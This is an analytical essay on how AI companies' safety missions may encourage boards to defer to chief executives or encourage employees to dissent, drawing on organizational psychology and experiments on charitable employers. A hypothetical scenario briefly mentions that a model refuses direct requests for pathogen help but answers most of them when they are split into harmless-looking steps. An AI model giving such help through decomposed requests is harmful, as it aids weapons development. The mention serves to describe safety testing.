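# How AI safety missions affect board deference and employee dissent

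## What an AI safety mission is, and who inside a company can challenge its leaders

Some companies that build artificial intelligence say they exist to make the technology safe or to ensure that it benefits humanity. A company's safety mission is this stated purpose, together with its leaders' appeals to it. The best-known examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both build frontier AI systems, the most capable that exist, and the leaders of both have warned that such systems could do catastrophic harm.

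Two groups inside a company can challenge its leaders. Directors, the members of the board, have legal power over the chief executive. Employees have very little formal power but often know more than the directors about what the company is doing. Board deference means that directors accept a chief executive's judgment without testing it, or despite their own doubts. Dissent means that any insider challenges a leader's decision, whether in a meeting, in public or by resigning. A safety mission could plausibly encourage either deference or dissent.

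### The stated missions, and how Anthropic came out of OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its 2018 charter, it described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." In law, a fiduciary duty requires someone who manages another person's affairs to put that person's interests first, but no ordinary member of the public could enforce OpenAI's promise.

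As a charity, OpenAI must also describe its mission on public tax forms, and that description has changed. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* reports that the form for 2022 described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form for 2024, filed in late 2025, omitted both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, takes the deletion as a sign that profit now ranks above safety. The timing supports this less than it appears to, because the shorter wording was already in the charter, and OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* links the rephrasing to 2019, when the laboratory added a for-profit arm to raise capital. Ebrahim argues more convincingly that it is hard to hold a board accountable for safety when its mission does not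 mention safety.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, gives the company's mission as ensuring "that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". Anthropic's legal purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its first public sale of shares. A 2021 version, which Willison (2026) quotes, also committed the company to responsible development, but for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

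Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, had left OpenAI in December 2020, and Contrary Research counts 14 other researchers who eventually made the same move. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some added that Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not get along. Amodei says in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer* that he had lost faith in the leaders' sincerity, while the people at the top still made the decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. These accounts come largely from people who chose Anthropic.

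### The founding argument

People who fear a technology do not usually found companies to build it. The justification that both companies have offered for doing so runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI is dangerous, possibly to humanity as a whole.
2. Somebody will build it whether or not we do.
3. The outcome will be better if the people who build it care about the danger.
4. We are such people.
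5. Only developers at the front have much influence over the outcome.

Therefore we must be at the front.

The second premise predates OpenAI. In a May 2015 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Elon Musk, later a co-founder, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it might therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Askell and colleagues state the premise conditionally, describing it as a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

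OpenAI's charter states the fifth premise more bluntly: OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Askell and colleagues add that commercial success is central to Anthropic's mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

The fourth premise, which usually goes unstated, matters most for dissent because it is about the character of particular people. An employee who doubts the chief executive's honesty or care is also doubting part of the case for the company's existence, so voicing that doubt is a much more serious step than complaining about a product. The same premise can also justify a revolt. Altman used the argument against Google in 2015, and the founders of Anthropic used it against him five years later.

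One provision of OpenAI's charter applies the third premise even where doing so would hurt OpenAI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and help it. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. However, the people who would judge whether a rival is safety-conscious are the same people who would have to stop competing.

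Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until the late summer of 2026, describes how this argument affects reasoning inside a company. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) accepts that the founders were sincere, but argues that once people believe their company is likelier than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead and can more easily justify compromises on safety that serve that end. They also have a reason to think badly of competitors, since the case for racing is weaker if the competitors are decent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in 2024, made a similar point in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), saying that companies conclude that their winning would be good for humanity because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". Neither shows that the argument is false. Zarkesh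 also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run, so believing the argument does not always lead a company to move faster.

### What a board can do, and whom it serves

A board of directors is the small group with final legal authority over a corporation. It appoints the chief executive, sets that person's pay, approves large commitments such as mergers and share sales, and oversees the managers, who run the company from day to day. Directors who have doubts can demand documents, hire their own lawyers or investigators, send a proposal back, or require their consent for certain decisions. They can also dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

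In a November 2015 email to Musk, which OpenAI later published, Altman proposed that OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule, so that staff would know about it too.

A veto is only as good as the information behind it, and most of what directors know about a company reaches them through the chief executive and the managers who report to that person. They also need to know whose interests they are defending. That depends on the legal form of the organization:

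| Legal form | Whom directors must serve | Who can usually go to court over it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit | The charitable purpose; the organization has no owners | The state attorney general |
| Ordinary company | The company and, through it, its shareholders | Shareholders |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders' financial interests, the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit, in balance | Shareholders with a large enough holding |

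Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 shows why a company's legal form might matter. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, considers what would have happened if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. Musk had offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth, and Gadinis says their duty to shareholders would have obliged them to sell anyway. The directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, could have taken that concern into account.

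Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that directors may consider the wider harm or good of deploying a particular AI system as well as the money it would earn. A board with that freedom may turn down a profitable release for humanity's sake, but it may also approve a risky one for the same reason. Ebrahim points out that the directors themselves decide how to weigh the interests and what to report about them. Public benefit is harder to measure than profit, so directors may end up deferring to the chief executive about what it requires.

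Since October 2025, OpenAI has combined a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, with a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the shares when the arrangement took effect. Ebrahim notes that on safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission. This is a strong check on paper, but the two boards have nearly the same members. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the restructuring, reports that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board, and OpenAI lists Altman among the Foundation's directors.

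At Anthropic, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, while a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects part of the board. Dario Amodei is a director and his sister chairs the board. Amodei argued for outside restraint in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He worries that neither companies nor governments can safely be in full charge of AI, and wants AI companies to have "more separation of power and accountability than is typical for private entities".

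### Exit, voice and loyalty

Employees cannot dismiss a chief executive, although Anthropic issues its staff a special class of share with votes on certain limited matters. Employees can speak up or leave, each in several ways.

The mildest form of dissent is voice, raising a concern or proposal with people inside the organization who could act on it. An engineer who tells a manager that a test was too short is using voice. Whistleblowing is reporting suspected wrongdoing to someone who can stop it, either inside the company or outside it, such as a regulator. The concept fits AI safety awkwardly because a decision can be reckless without breaking any rule. Public criticism reaches everyone, including people with no power to fix the problem. Employees can also resign, quietly or with an explanation. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic over safety concerns in September 2026 and, as Nolan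 reports, spoke to protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organization that is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Exit requires no argument, but it tends to remove first the people who care most about quality, who would also have been the most forceful critics. Loyalty, in Hirschman's scheme, is an attachment that holds people back from leaving, and it does not have to mean obedience. Loyal members who stay have more reason to push for change. They can push harder if the leaders believe they might still leave, a threat that disappears when loyalty is so strong that nobody ever would.

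Amodei's departure from OpenAI was almost purely what Hirschman called exit. Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don't have* (2026) quotes a June 2026 interview in which Amodei said that there is no use arguing with people whose vision you do not share and whom you do not trust, and that instead "you go off and do your thing". Hirschman's typical leaver was a customer who switched to an existing competitor, whereas Amodei and his colleagues founded a new one. This is an unusually strong form of exit, and very few employees are able to do it.

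Hirschman also observed that some organizations produce things, good or bad, that nobody can escape, so members who resign must still live with what the organization does. They may stay because they believe matters would go worse without them, and that reason grows stronger as things get worse. An AI researcher who expects the technology to affect every human being is in this position. The belief may keep a determined critic in the company for years, but it may also serve as a standing excuse for putting off both the argument and the resignation.

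### Two rival answers

On one view, a safety mission is a standard by which insiders judge the leader. A researcher can object that a hurried release does not fit what the company has promised, without claiming to know better than the chief executive. The mission also gives directors a reason to refuse a profitable plan, and in a public benefit corporation it gives them a legal ground to do so.

The opposite view is that the mission gives people a reason to trust the leader and stay quiet. If the company exists to protect humanity, and the people who run it have given up easier lives to do so, it seems ungenerous to doubt them and dangerous to slow them down. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people immersed in the Silicon Valley "bubble" might not even ask the right questions about public benefit.

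Anthropic's published values can support both dissent and deference. *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes the mission as "the final arbiter in our decisions" and adds that "none of us are bystanders" where it is concerned, which reads like an invitation to object. In the same passage, Anthropic says the mission creates trust and lets staff "act swiftly together". Elsewhere in the document, it asks them to assume good intentions even when they disagree.

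The two views predict different behaviour. If the mission works as a standard, insiders should cite it against leaders while they still work there, and more often the further a decision strays from it. Directors should sometimes use it to block something lucrative, and the firmest believers should be among the readiest to object. If the mission works as a reason for trust, the firmest believers should object least, directors should approve plans they have not examined, and people should cite the mission as their reason for keeping doubts to themselves. Criticism should then come mostly from people who have already left. Zarkesh's letter is slight evidence for this second pattern, since Zarkesh writes of recognising the extent of their own motivated reasoning only after leaving. But the letter is one person's recollection, written after changing sides.

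A third possibility is that the mission makes no difference, and directors and staff would challenge their leaders about as often as people in similar jobs elsewhere. Michael Froman put the cynic's version of this to Amodei in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series*, that "mission first" is all marketing.

Counting objections can't establish whether a safety mission makes employees more or less willing to challenge their leaders. Employees may stay silent because they agree, because they are afraid, or because they own a lot of company shares, and outsiders can't tell which. Frequent objections are also hard to interpret. Anthropic drew most of its early staff from people already worried about AI, who might argue with their bosses anywhere, so the most helpful comparison would be between similar people with and without the mission. The subject of the objection matters too. An employee may feel free to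 say that a release breaks the company's safety promises, yet never ask whether the company should be building the system at all. The mission would then be giving that employee a standard for judging the release, but also a reason not to question the decision to build the system.

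## Why a moral mission might silence people or embolden them

Suppose an AI company with a safety mission is a week away from launching a new model. A researcher has been testing whether the model will help someone make a dangerous pathogen. It refuses direct requests, but when she breaks a request into harmless-looking steps, it answers most of them. The model has failed by the company's own criteria. The chief executive has told staff that the launch is essential to the mission, because it will pay for next year's safety research and because a less careful rival is about to release something similar. The directors have approved the date. They have read only one line about the testing, "some mitigations still in progress", in a briefing.

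The researcher must decide whether to press the matter, and with whom. A director who hears about it must decide whether to ask for the results and perhaps delay the launch. Psychologists and business ethicists have proposed several conflicting theories that bear on what these two people would do. Most of the theories concern employees, or members of groups in general. Applying them to directors takes some extrapolation, since a director has a legal duty to oversee the chief executive but spends far less time at the company than an employee does.

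### Loyalty to the stated mission

*Whistle Blowing and Rational Loyalty* (Vandekerckhove and Commers, 2004) argues that whistleblowing is compatible with loyalty to an employer, although people often see it as a conflict between that loyalty and a duty to the public. A complex, decentralized organization needs its staff both to be loyal and to report wrongdoing. These needs conflict only if loyalty means attachment to the organization's current managers and habits. The paper instead proposes "rational loyalty" to the organization's explicit mission statement, goals, values and code of conduct.

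On this account, the researcher is being loyal when she reports the failed test. If the company has promised not to release models that help people make pathogens, the chief executive is departing from what everyone agreed to, and the researcher need only cite the written promise to show it. A director can cite it too, and also has a duty that arises before any particular launch. Vandekerckhove and Commers hold that an organization that asks for this kind of loyalty must provide a whistleblowing channel in return. A rationally loyal director would therefore want to know whether the researcher could reach the board without going through the chief executive.

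This theory is mainly about what people ought to be loyal to, and their actual loyalties are messier. *Conflicting Loyalties* (a 2025 paper on whistleblowing and cognitive abstraction) points out that would-be whistleblowers may feel loyal to the colleague their report would harm. Our researcher may be fond of the product manager whose year of work she is about to spoil. AI companies complicate the theory further, because a chief executive who wants to launch can cite the mission's case for staying at the frontier.

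### When the most devoted members object

In 2008 the psychologist Dominic Packer proposed the normative conflict model, which tries to explain when members of a group really do challenge it. One might expect the people with the strongest organizational identification, those who define themselves most by their membership, to conform the most. Packer argues that they do so only while they see little wrong with how the group behaves. "Normative conflict" is his name for a gap that a member perceives between the group's current norms and some better standard. Gutworth (2013), in *Applying the Normative Conflict Model to Organizational Deviance*, sets out the combinations:

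| | Member sees little wrong with the norm | Member thinks the norm is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong identification | Conforms | Dissents, in order to change the norm |
| Weak identification | Mostly conforms, but may ignore the norm out of indifference | Disengages, by withdrawing effort or leaving |

*Voices of Loyal Members* (Jung and Choi, 2025) offers several reasons why the most devoted members might be the ones to risk dissent. Strong identifiers care about the group's interests even at some cost to themselves, and they tend to have higher status, so they expect people to listen. Their attachment also lasts through bad news. Jung and Choi contrast identification with affective commitment, a positive emotional bond that may fade when the organization stops treating someone well. A person who identifies with a company can be ashamed of it and still feel part of it, and the shame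 gives them a reason to act.

In the example, the norm is that the company keeps to its launch date even when a test fails. A researcher who identifies with the company and thinks the launch would betray its values would probably object. One who is there for the salary would probably start considering other jobs. The most committed directors would be the hardest to placate, while a director who sits on five other boards might not seek another term.

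But whether the member dissents depends on what she thinks is harmful. If the chief executive convinces the researcher that a delay would hurt the company more than the flaw would, she no longer sees a conflict, and her devotion leads her to conform. Jung and Choi relay the suggestion that strong identifiers hold back until a problem has become serious, which is little use when a launch is days away. In *Tough Love*, Packer and Miners (2014) describe dissent as often involving a choice between conflicting goals. The researcher may want the model to be safe and also want her team to hold together in a hard week.

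Rivalry may influence that choice. The Group Processes Lab lists a paper by Packer on "not airing our dirty laundry", whose subtitle states that contexts involving another group suppress criticism among strongly identified members. Employees who accept a safety-focused AI company's founding argument are always comparing themselves with less careful rivals, so the same people the model describes as dissenters have a constant reason to keep quiet in front of outsiders.

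### A broken mission as a broken contract

A psychological contract is the set of unwritten promises that employees believe their employer has made to them. Researchers used to study promises about pay, job security and careers. Thompson and Bunderson (2003), in *Violations of principle*, argued that an employer can also offer "ideological currency". Deng, Coyle-Shapiro and colleagues (2022), in *Serving the cause when my organization does not*, describe this as an exchange in which the organization owes its staff a credible commitment to a cause, and they owe it their help in promoting that cause. Doctors, for example, expect a hospital to care about health, and zookeepers expect a zoo to care about the animals.

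When an employer breaks a promise about pay, the employee is the victim and tends to retaliate by doing less, but when it abandons a cause, the victims are other people. The launch would not cheat our researcher, and it might make her richer if she owns shares. She would be angry on behalf of the people exposed to the risk, and because the work was part of how she saw herself. Thompson and Bunderson therefore expected that some employees would try to "rectify the violation on moral grounds" instead of withdrawing. Our researcher might take the test result to the chief executive and, if that failed, to the board.

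Jones and Griep (2018), in *I Can Only Work So Hard Before I Burn Out*, describe a personal "zone of acceptance" within which employees tolerate lapses without treating them as breaches. They also describe "moral hot buttons", actions that employees treat as a breach no matter how well the organization has behaved before, such as when a company devoted to human rights moves work to places with abusive conditions. Cutting a test from three weeks to two might fall inside the researcher's zone of acceptance, while launching after a failed pathogen test might not. Jones and Griep argue that the zone shrinks with each breach. Someone who has accepted two large compromises may therefore revolt over a smaller third one, which can surprise managers who remember her as reasonable.

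How the researcher explains the lapse also matters. She may decide that the company broke its word on purpose or that she misunderstood the promise. Jones and Griep, following Thompson and Bunderson, add two explanations specific to organizations with a cause. The organization may have begun to put its own survival first, or it may have adopted a partner's values. A researcher who suspects that investors or a large customer set the launch date could use either explanation.

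Still, a breach may not lead to protest under this theory, because employees can try to rescue a cause without confronting anyone. Deng and colleagues propose that people brood over the breach, reaffirm their own values, and then serve the cause directly or improve their skills. The researcher might spend the weekend building a better filter for pathogen requests and never mention the test to anyone senior. The chief executive would take this for exemplary dedication. Jones and Griep expect such extra effort to end in burnout if the breaches continue.

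Most directors have no comparable contract with the chief executive, because they help to make the promises. A director who joined for the sake of safety is an exception. Suppose the chief executive assured this director that the board could stop any release. If the other directors then approve the launch with little scrutiny, the contract theory predicts that this director will object and perhaps resign. *Actively Coping with Violation* reports that most employees respond constructively at first and may later threaten to resign if nobody repairs the damage, but a week leaves little time for those stages.

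### How a good cause can excuse bad conduct

Other theorists think that moral goodness can itself lead to misconduct. *Exploring the dark side of NGO moral goodness* (De Bruin Cardoso, Kaptein and Meijs, 2024) offers a framework for explaining misconduct in non-governmental organizations (NGOs), such as aid charities. People inside an NGO see its mission, morals and members as good, and sometimes come to glorify them. The framework calls this glorification an NGO halo, and says it can lead to unethical behaviour by three routes.

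*Moral justification* comes from glorifying the mission until people put it above every other consideration and believe the end justifies the means. De Bruin Cardoso (2025) gives the example of an NGO that bypasses regulations to deliver aid faster. Our researcher might tell herself that a flawed release is justified because it keeps a worse company out of the lead. The director could know every detail of the failed test and still vote for the launch for the same reason.

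*Moral superiority* comes from glorifying the organization's morals, which its members then rank above the law or social norms. De Bruin Cardoso cites Women on Waves, which offers abortions in countries where they are illegal. Many people would call that admirable, which shows that defying outside rules is not always wrong. An AI company's staff might regard a government testing standard as crude, written by people who understand the models less well than they do. The researcher would then not think of telling a regulator, and the director would discount an outside expert's warning.

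With *moral naivety*, members glorify one another, rely on trust instead of oversight, and dismiss or play down misconduct. The researcher assumes that somebody above her must have weighed the result. The director does not ask for it, believing that nobody worries about dangerous AI more than these people do. This is probably the most important of the three routes for board deference, because the harm can happen without anyone deciding to accept it, whereas a director who justifies a flawed launch has at least looked at the flaw.

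The framework in de Bruin Cardoso's *The NGO Halo effect* was built for charities and may apply only partly to AI companies. It traces the perception of goodness to three features of NGOs: they are private, they are voluntary, and they do not distribute profits. A company that has sold shares to the public lacks the last feature, and staff who are getting rich may find it harder to see one another as morally exceptional. But the founding argument already assumes that the company's people are the careful ones, which is close to the belief that moral naivety requires. The interviews and surveys that support the framework so far concern misconduct in NGOs. Applying it to silence relies on the inference that people who have justified a decision, or never examined it, see nothing to object to.

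Kaptein (2022), in *A Paradox of Ethics*, extends the worry to any organization that becomes more ethical. He proposes that oversight relaxes until someone visibly abuses the freedom, and that people hide defects because they disapprove of them more strongly. A failed safety test is more embarrassing at a company famous for safety, which may be why it was described as "some mitigations still in progress". Kaptein also proposes that auditors, journalists and other evaluators search harder for flaws in an organization with a good name, because finding one is more rewarding. The same reputation could therefore make the director complacent and the researcher more zealous. Outsiders may also hold the organization to a higher standard. A replication project on ten moral judgement effects describes a "higher standard effect", in which people condemn the head of a charity for a small perk they would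 forgive in a company executive.

### Moral licensing and the unfalsifiable license

Moral licensing is a proposed psychological effect in which past good deeds free people to do things they would otherwise avoid "for fear of feeling or appearing immoral" (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010, *Moral self-licensing*). It might work in two ways. On the *moral credits* view, good deeds earn credit that offsets later lapses. People at a company that delayed a model last year at great expense might feel entitled to a lapse now, although everyone would still recognize it as a lapse. On the *moral credentials* view, the good deed changes how the later act looks. People who once delayed a model for safety's sake don't seem reckless, so their decision to launch another looks like a considered judgment.

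Credentials seem the more likely danger in the example. *Licensing via Credentials* notes that in theory they work best when the later act is ambiguous. A failed safety test is usually ambiguous, because the criteria may have been too strict or a real attacker might lack the skill to use the answers.

The director would be excusing someone else's conduct. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* calls this observer-licensing, meaning that people condemn an act less when they know that the person who did it has behaved well before. A chief executive who has given up revenue for safety would get the benefit of the doubt on the launch. The researcher might also license her own silence. According to a later review that Effron co-wrote, people can feel licensed just by seeing fellow group members do good, so she could feel licensed by the company's record without having contributed to it. Licensing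 may depend on an audience, since *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) pooled experiments and found a stronger effect when others were watching.

Good deeds can also make people behave better afterwards, because they want to be consistent. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* concludes that consistency is more likely when people think abstractly about how a deed expresses their values, and licensing is more likely when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. A speech about why the company exists might therefore do less harm in launch week than a slide listing last year's safety achievements. According to the review that Effron co-wrote, licensing also seems most likely when people do not regard morality as central to who they are, which should make a deeply committed researcher less susceptible to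 it.

An unfalsifiable license is a moral claim to authority that its holder treats as confirmed whatever happens. For example, the chief executive might claim the right to decide about the launch because this company can be trusted with dangerous technology. If the test had gone well, the chief executive would have taken the result as confirmation that the company is careful. Since it went badly, the chief executive replies that a less responsible company would never have run it. If the researcher complains, the chief executive treats her complaint as evidence of an open culture, and if she doesn't, he or she treats her silence as evidence of trust.

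Moral licensing is a causal claim that psychologists can test by comparing people who have just done something good with people who have not. Whether someone holds an unfalsifiable license depends on how that person uses an argument, and the person need not feel virtuous. A board can test for it by asking the chief executive what result would count against the claim, then watching what happens when that result arrives. Either can occur without the other. A director who approves the launch because of last year's delay is relying on a real record that could have been worse, while a chief executive with no record can still treat every event as vindication. The remedies also differ. If the board had written down in advance which test results would stop a launch, the chief executive would have had less room to reinterpret the failure, but the same document might worsen licensing if the directors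 came to see it as a good deed already done.

### Wrongdoing for the company, and deference to an admired leader

The researcher might do more than keep quiet. If someone asks her to summarize the failed test for the board, she could write "passed with caveats". Elizabeth Umphress and John Bingham named this unethical pro-organizational behaviour, which means breaking ethical standards to benefit one's organization. *The Effect of Supervisor Identification on Unethical Pro-Supervisor Behavior* summarizes their model: people do this because they feel they owe the organization something or because they identify with it, and they neutralize the moral problem. *From Citizenship Pressure to Pro-Group Unethical Behavior* gives a typical rationalization: "I am doing this for the benefit of the organization, not myself." With a safety mission, people can tell themselves they are doing it for humanity.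 A director might similarly approve a public statement that omits the failed test.

Strong identification leads to concealment here, whereas in Packer's model it leads to dissent. The theories are compatible if a person's response depends on which harm they are considering. A researcher thinking about next week sees a company that needs its launch, while one thinking about the next five years may see a company that lied about a pathogen test. Pressure probably makes people focus on the short term. *When good citizens do bad things for their organization* warns that dependable employees under strain and insecurity may become more likely to justify wrongdoing as necessary for the organization.

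Followers can stay silent out of admiration for a leader, without doing anything wrong. The sociologist Max Weber described charismatic authority as resting on followers' belief that a leader has exceptional qualities, rather than on law or custom. People who believe this may treat their own doubts as evidence that they have missed something. *The double-edged sword effect of ethical leadership on constructive deviance* suggests, in terms of Packer's model, how a similar process might work when staff see a leader as ethical, though not necessarily charismatic. Such a leader discusses values with subordinates, accepts reasonable suggestions and makes the organization's norms seem more legitimate. Employees then see less conflict between those norms and better ones, so they have less reason to break the organization's norms.

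Some of this is healthy, since a leader who has improved the norms leaves less to object to. It becomes a problem when the leader's legitimacy carries over to a decision that does not deserve it. If the chief executive has invited objections all year and now says calmly that the launch is right, the researcher may conclude that she has misread her own results. The director is in a worse position, with no results of their own to consult, and hears about the company mostly from the chief executive, whom everybody admires.

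### What the predictions turn on

The theories conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different circumstances. One difference is whether people are loyal to the mission or to the leader. Sun, Shi and Wang (2022), in *Re-examine the influence of organizational identification on unethical pro-supervisor behavior*, argue that identifying with an organization can restrain people from doing wrong for a supervisor, whose interests may differ from the organization's. Identifying with the leader may do the opposite. *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees' Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour* reports that leaders' misconduct spreads most readily to staff who identify strongly with them and care less about being moral. The researcher can test her own loyalty by asking whether the sentence "the chief executive is wrong about the mission" makes sense to her. It may not make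 sense if the company's case for existing depends on its founders' character.

The mission must also be specific enough for someone to breach it. A promise to benefit humanity is too broad for any single launch to clearly violate, unlike a promise never to release a model that fails a stated test. A vague mission gives the rationally loyal employee no text to cite and the aggrieved one no definite breach to complain of. It also makes the decision more ambiguous, and moral credentials should work best when decisions are ambiguous. A specific commitment gives directors a yes-or-no question instead of a hard argument about humanity's interests, although a board that can enforce a commitment can usually rewrite it too.

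Finally, people look to see whether others agree. If seven colleagues nod when the product manager says the model is ready, the researcher may think she is alone, even if several of them share her doubts. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *Redefining Loyalty* notes that groups are especially likely to reject deviant members when they feel insecure about their standing, and a company with a rival about to launch fits that description. It is less clear that dissent becomes steadily riskier as agreement strengthens. Earlier work on norms suggests it does, but *Whether groups value agreement or dissent depends on the strength of consensus* predicts a curved relationship for groups making a particular decision.

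Chen and Treviño (2022) argue in *Promotive and Prohibitive Ethical Voice* that a coworker who backs an ethical objection on the spot can amplify it and sway others. They also argue that the wording of the objection affects whether anyone will back it. Colleagues who hear "We must not release a dangerous model" may feel accused, while "We could release a safer one in three weeks" gives them a proposal to support. A director could put the same proposal to the board.

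## Experiments on moral missions, misconduct and obedience

Experimenters have tested several of the effects these theories rely on, usually one at a time and in settings unlike a boardroom. Some hired workers for an employer that gave to charity and counted how many cheated. Others looked for moral licensing, studied when people with strong moral convictions defy an authority, or examined how followers react to an inspiring leader.

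### Cheating a charitable employer

List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, to transcribe images. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. They received part of their pay in advance and could cheat by keeping it and abandoning the job, or by reporting that readable images were unreadable. Some workers were told that the employer would donate to UNICEF's education programmes. In the journal version, which covers more than 1,500 workers, 24% more workers cheated when the employer gave to charity. This is a relative increase, so if 25 in 100 workers cheated without the message, about 31 in 100 would cheat with it.

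The working paper gives different figures, over 3,000 workers and 20%, and List and Momeni don't explain the change in either abstract. They most likely dropped an experiment. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, which describes the working paper, mentions a second experiment in which the employer cut wages and spent more on charity. Redirecting 5% of the wage raised cheating by 25%, and redirecting 29% raised it by 53%. Dropping this experiment would shrink the sample, and would be reasonable, since a pay cut might make people cheat wherever the money went. But it wouldn't explain the change from 20% to 24%, because the magazine attributes the 20% to the first experiment. List and Momeni presumably also changed which workers or messages they compared.

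Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, got the opposite result on the same platform. They hired 697 workers to make five market-research calls for an eyewear company. Some workers read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in a developing country for every pair it sold, and the rest read that customers got a second pair free. Burbano and Chiles secretly owned all the phone numbers and made sure nobody answered, so an honest worker could only report leaving five voicemails. More than 60% of the workers lied at least once.

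Workers with the charitable employer falsely reported an average of 0.37 fewer voicemails, compared with an overall average of 2.5. The reduction was 0.65 in an analysis that accounted for overlap with an honour code that some workers had to sign. The charitable message made no difference to a bolder lie, inventing survey answers to claim bonuses of 25 cents each.

A companion survey of about 200 full-time employees suggests why the message worked. Burbano and Chiles described a similar job and asked them how likely they would be to lie. Those who read the charitable message and believed the employer was doing good expected to lie less, apparently because they would feel bad about it, while those who read it and didn't believe it expected to lie more. *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well* (Cassar and Meier, 2017) also found that charitable incentives can backfire when workers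 see them as a way of raising profits. Staff who think their AI company's mission is marketing might therefore behave worse than staff at a company that never claimed to have a mission.

In *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2022) ran a larger experiment with 3,907 workers, who had to enter text on five websites. Of the workers who read no message about the employer's values, 22% skipped at least one site, compared with about 19% of those who read that the employer gave to social and environmental causes and 20% of those who read that it valued honesty and fairness. Before adjustment, these differences could be due to chance. After adjusting for the workers' characteristics, Burbano and Chiles estimated that either message reduced skipping by about three percentage points. False bonus claims also fell this time.

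Some workers were told that 5% of jobs would undergo a quality check. For these workers the values messages made little further difference, and fewer of them agreed that the employer trusted its workers (72%, against 78% of the others). But false bonus claims were lowest, at 6%, among workers who received both the social message and the warning, against nearly 11% among those who received neither. The warning may have made the mission less useful, but it didn't make workers less honest, so these results are a weak reason for a director not to check up on idealistic staff.

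The two teams' results are compatible if workers' honesty depends on who gets credit for the good deed. Cheating rose by 30% in the group that List and Momeni told the employer was donating "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". Burbano and Chiles point out that the working paper's main results were statistically significant only with this wording. Workers may feel entitled to a lapse if they share credit for helping UNICEF, but may feel they owe their employer honesty if it gets the credit for giving glasses to children.

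This is still a guess. One wording's effect was statistically significant and the other's was not, which doesn't establish that the effects differed. The two teams also used different jobs and ways of paying. A single experiment that tested both messages in both jobs would be a fairer test. AI companies use both kinds of message. When Anthropic tells its staff that none of them are bystanders, it gives them a personal share in the mission, which is closer to the wording associated with more cheating.

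### How well moral licensing has replicated

List and Momeni attribute their result to moral licensing, an effect that psychologists have had great trouble reproducing. In 2001 Monin and Miller reported that people who had the chance to choose a Black woman for one hypothetical job were then more willing to prefer a white man for another. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had just done good would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if licensing had no effect.

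Published studies of moral licensing had larger effects than unpublished ones, a sign that researchers and journals had been leaving out studies that failed to find the effect. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this with two methods, which gave effects of 0.18 and −0.05 (effectively zero). They suspected that the true effect lay between the two. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) later put the effect at 0.11.

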